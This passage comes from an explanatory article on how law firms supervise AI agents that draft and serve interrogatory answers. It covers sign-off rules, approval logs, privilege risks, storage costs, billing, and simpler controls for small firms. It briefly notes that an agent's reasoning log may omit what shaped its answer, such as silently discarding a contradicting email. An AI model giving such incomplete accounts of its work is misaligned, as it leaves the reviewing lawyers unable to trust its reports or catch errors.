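| Serving the answers | Yes, by a lawyer, and the client must sign | Binding federal rules on signatures; advisory guidance on client information | Signatures, approved version, recipient, time |

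Serving the answers means formally delivering them to the other side. California's strictest provision, on court filings, doesn't apply directly because parties normally don't file interrogatory answers with the court. The provisions on client information and on acting for a client apply, but they are advisory.

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set the binding requirement. Under Rule 33, the person who makes the answers must sign them, and the lawyer must sign any objections. For a company, an officer or other representative signs the answers. Rule 26(g) also requires a lawyer to sign the whole response, which certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. If the certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction. So the agent can email the signed answers, but it can't sign for the person answering or the lawyer.

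The agent may also fail to object to a question that asks for privileged information. The company may then lose the objection, because Rule 33 generally treats objections that aren't raised in time as waived. When screening for privilege, the lawyer should therefore look for missing objections as well as disclosures of privileged information.

Here is how the log entry for serving the answers might look:

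| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Email answers to first set of interrogatories to opposing counsel |
| Agent | Discovery agent, model version of November 2 |
| Recipient and attachments | One address, checked against the court docket; one attachment |
| Sources shown | Cleaning log, staff schedule; one document set aside as possibly privileged |
| First review | L. Chen, associate, November 18, 10:20 a.m.: refused version 3; Answer 7 conflicts with another document; sent to partner |
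| Second review | M. Okafor, partner, November 18, 3:40 p.m.: rewrote Answer 7 and approved version 4 |
| Reason for change | Attorney note 14 (restricted access) |
| Signatures | Company officer, under oath; M. Okafor for the response and objections |
| Release | November 18, 4:05 p.m.; fingerprint matched version 4 |

The entry refers to a separate note instead of repeating what the manager told the lawyer, so someone can confirm that a partner approved the answers without reading a privileged email.

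### Where the call for records comes from

None of the bar texts from California, Oregon and Washington expressly requires a record of the lawyer's review. The closest express requirement concerns citations and comes from the New York courts rather than a bar. According to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), the courts issued a guide in October under which attorneys need not disclose that they used AI but must verify every citation and document it. The supermarket's answers contain no citations, so this requirement wouldn't affect them.

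Leong reports that the West Virginia bar's Legal Ethics Opinion 24-01 calls for the client's written informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential data into a generative AI tool. The consent form would show that the supermarket company agreed to the use of AI, but not that anyone checked Answer 7.

A second reason to keep records is that Rule 5.1 requires managing lawyers to oversee the firm's work. The State Bar of California reminded them in an email advisory that this oversight extends to generative AI, and its Practical Guidance makes lawyers responsible for "appropriate monitoring and access controls" on agents.

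These duties don't explicitly require a log of each approval. A managing lawyer in a three-person office could monitor an agent by sitting next to the person who uses it. In a firm with 200 lawyers, managers probably couldn't know whether anyone follows the approval policy without some record, so the duty to oversee comes close to a duty to keep one. A disciplinary body might not draw that inference from the rule.

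The explicit advice to keep logs comes from commentators. Leong includes logging among the controls she presents as the outcome of California's 2026 guidance. The guidance supports several of these controls, including limited access and human approval, but it doesn't mention logs. Akerman wants independent audits and real-time monitoring, and wants courts to require lawyers to disclose the steps they took to verify an agent's work.

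Commentators recommend recording the review mainly because a lawyer may have to prove the supervision later. The "accountability diffusion" that Thomson Reuters describes would make that harder. The argument is good because many of the relevant legal tests depend on what the lawyer did. If the shopper's lawyer challenges Answer 7 a year later, the company's lawyer will have to show a reasonable inquiry, and may remember little about one answer out of 25. The lawyer can use the log to show that an associate noticed the conflict and a partner resolved it before anyone served the answers.

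A log can also hurt the firm. If it shows that the partner approved all 25 answers in 90 seconds, it is better evidence for the other side than no log. But having no record would also look bad, and with a log, a manager could see the 90-second approvals and stop them.

### What logs can't do safely or prove

A log of an agent's work can contain a client's secrets, the lawyer's strategy and the text of privileged documents. If a firm restricts each agent to one client's folder but stores every agent's log in the same place, an agent that can read the logs can still see other clients' information. Access to a log should be at least as limited as access to the client's file. If a vendor stores the log, the firm also has to find out who can read it and how long the vendor keeps it.

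The other side in a lawsuit may ask for the log. In federal court, the work-product rule generally protects documents that lawyers and their representatives prepare for litigation, and it gives the most protection to a lawyer's opinions and theories. Much of an agent's log probably qualifies, but a firm that uses part of a log to prove that it was careful may have to hand over related parts. In a malpractice suit, the firm's own client may ask for the log, and the firm would have much less basis for withholding it.

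The Florida draft, as Robert reported, warns about clients' own AI chats. A lawyer's log is easier to protect than those chats because the lawyer creates it while representing the client, but the warning is still a good reason not to give the client a copy, which they could paste into a chatbot.

A firm that keeps every prompt, every document the agent opened and every intermediate draft will pay little for storage, but much more if lawyers have to read those records. Suppose the agent takes 400 steps to answer the interrogatories and the firm runs 50 tasks of that size a month. The firm would accumulate 240,000 entries a year. If a court ordered it to produce the log for this one task, a lawyer who spent 30 seconds checking each entry for privilege would need more than three hours, at a cost of $1,000.

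A reasonable compromise is to keep the short approval record as long as the client's file and delete the detailed log after a few months. The firm has to suspend deletion when it expects a dispute in which the log could be evidence. If an agent is new or has recently made a serious mistake, the firm may want to keep the detailed log longer so that someone can work out what went wrong.

Many products also display an agent's reasoning, which a firm can save as a reasoning log. These logs can help a reviewer find mistakes, but they may leave out something that affected the model's answer, so they aren't a reliable account of how the model reached it. In the example, the agent might write that the cleaning log confirms an inspection at 2:10 without mentioning that it had disregarded an email that contradicted this.

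Even a complete and accurate reasoning log would record only the agent's work and wouldn't show that a lawyer had reviewed it. A click on "approve" is only slightly better evidence. The most convincing evidence is something the lawyer would have struggled to produce without reading the draft, such as the associate's refusal, the call to the manager or the rewritten answer. But lawyers shouldn't make pointless edits just to leave such evidence. If an answer is correct, a brief note of which sources the lawyer checked is enough.

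### Who pays for the review

Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour would need ten hours to answer the 25 interrogatories without the agent, for a fee of $3,000. With the agent, the lawyer spends half an hour on instructions and access, five minutes checking each answer, and 55 minutes on privilege questions and the call to the manager. That comes to three and a half hours, or $1,050.

An hourly client pays for the three and a half hours. California's bar lets lawyers charge for the time they actually spend writing prompts and reviewing and editing output. New York lawyers may not bill for time that AI saved them or for learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, but they may bill for checking AI's work, according to Captain Compliance. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Does AI-Charged Practice Change Ethical Billing Practices?* reaches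 much the same result from the ordinary rule that lawyers bill one hour for each hour they work.

The firm therefore can't charge for the other six and a half hours, which would have brought in $1,950. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's bar cautions lawyers to be open with clients about their use of AI so that they don't inflate their bills. An approval log can help because the client can compare it with the invoice. A bill for two hours of review will be hard to defend if the log shows that the lawyer had the draft open for four minutes.

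The firm bears most of the cost of the checkpoint. California's bar treats subscriptions for general drafting, research or document review tools as overhead, like a library, which the firm covers from its fees. An approval screen that the firm uses in every case is also overhead. If the firm pays for a custom tool for one client's case, it can charge that client the actual cost, as long as the fee agreement clearly discloses this. Adding a markup requires the client's informed written consent.

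How a firm charges affects how carefully its lawyers are likely to review. Under hourly billing, the firm earns money for time spent checking. California's bar suggests flat fees for predictable work, but under a flat fee, time spent on review reduces the firm's profit. If the firm charges $1,500 for the interrogatories, three and a half hours of work earns it about $430 an hour, while skimming the answers and finishing in one hour earns it the full $1,500. The same problem arises when a lawyer works for a share of the settlement. Firms that use flat fees should include review time in the price and shouldn't reward lawyers for how quickly they approve work.

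### Small firms

Small firms spread the cost of setting up a checkpoint over fewer cases. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour spends 20 hours choosing a product, configuring its permissions and testing it, the setup costs $6,000. In the first year, that is $500 per case for a solo lawyer who uses the agent on 12 cases and $10 per case for a firm that uses it on 600. The solo lawyer may also have no one to configure the software or take over approvals during a trial.

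California's bar says that firm size partly determines how lawyers' obligations apply. That could justify simpler controls and records in a small office, but the guidance still requires a lawyer to approve every court filing.

A solo lawyer can get most of the protection without special software. The lawyer gives the agent a copy of one client's folder and no access to email or the court's filing site. The agent saves its draft to the folder, and the lawyer reads it, corrects it and sends it from their own account. The agent's draft, the corrected version and the sent email show what the lawyer changed and when the final version went out. If the lawyer bills by the hour, the time entry shows how long the review took. Lawyers who charge a flat fee or a share of the settlement may not keep time entries, so they would need to note in the file the date and what they checked.

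The lawyer loses some convenience because the agent can't send even a routine scheduling email. For someone who sends a few dozen messages a day, that is probably less of a burden than maintaining a system of permissions. The lawyer can allow more later if the agent proves reliable with that kind of message.
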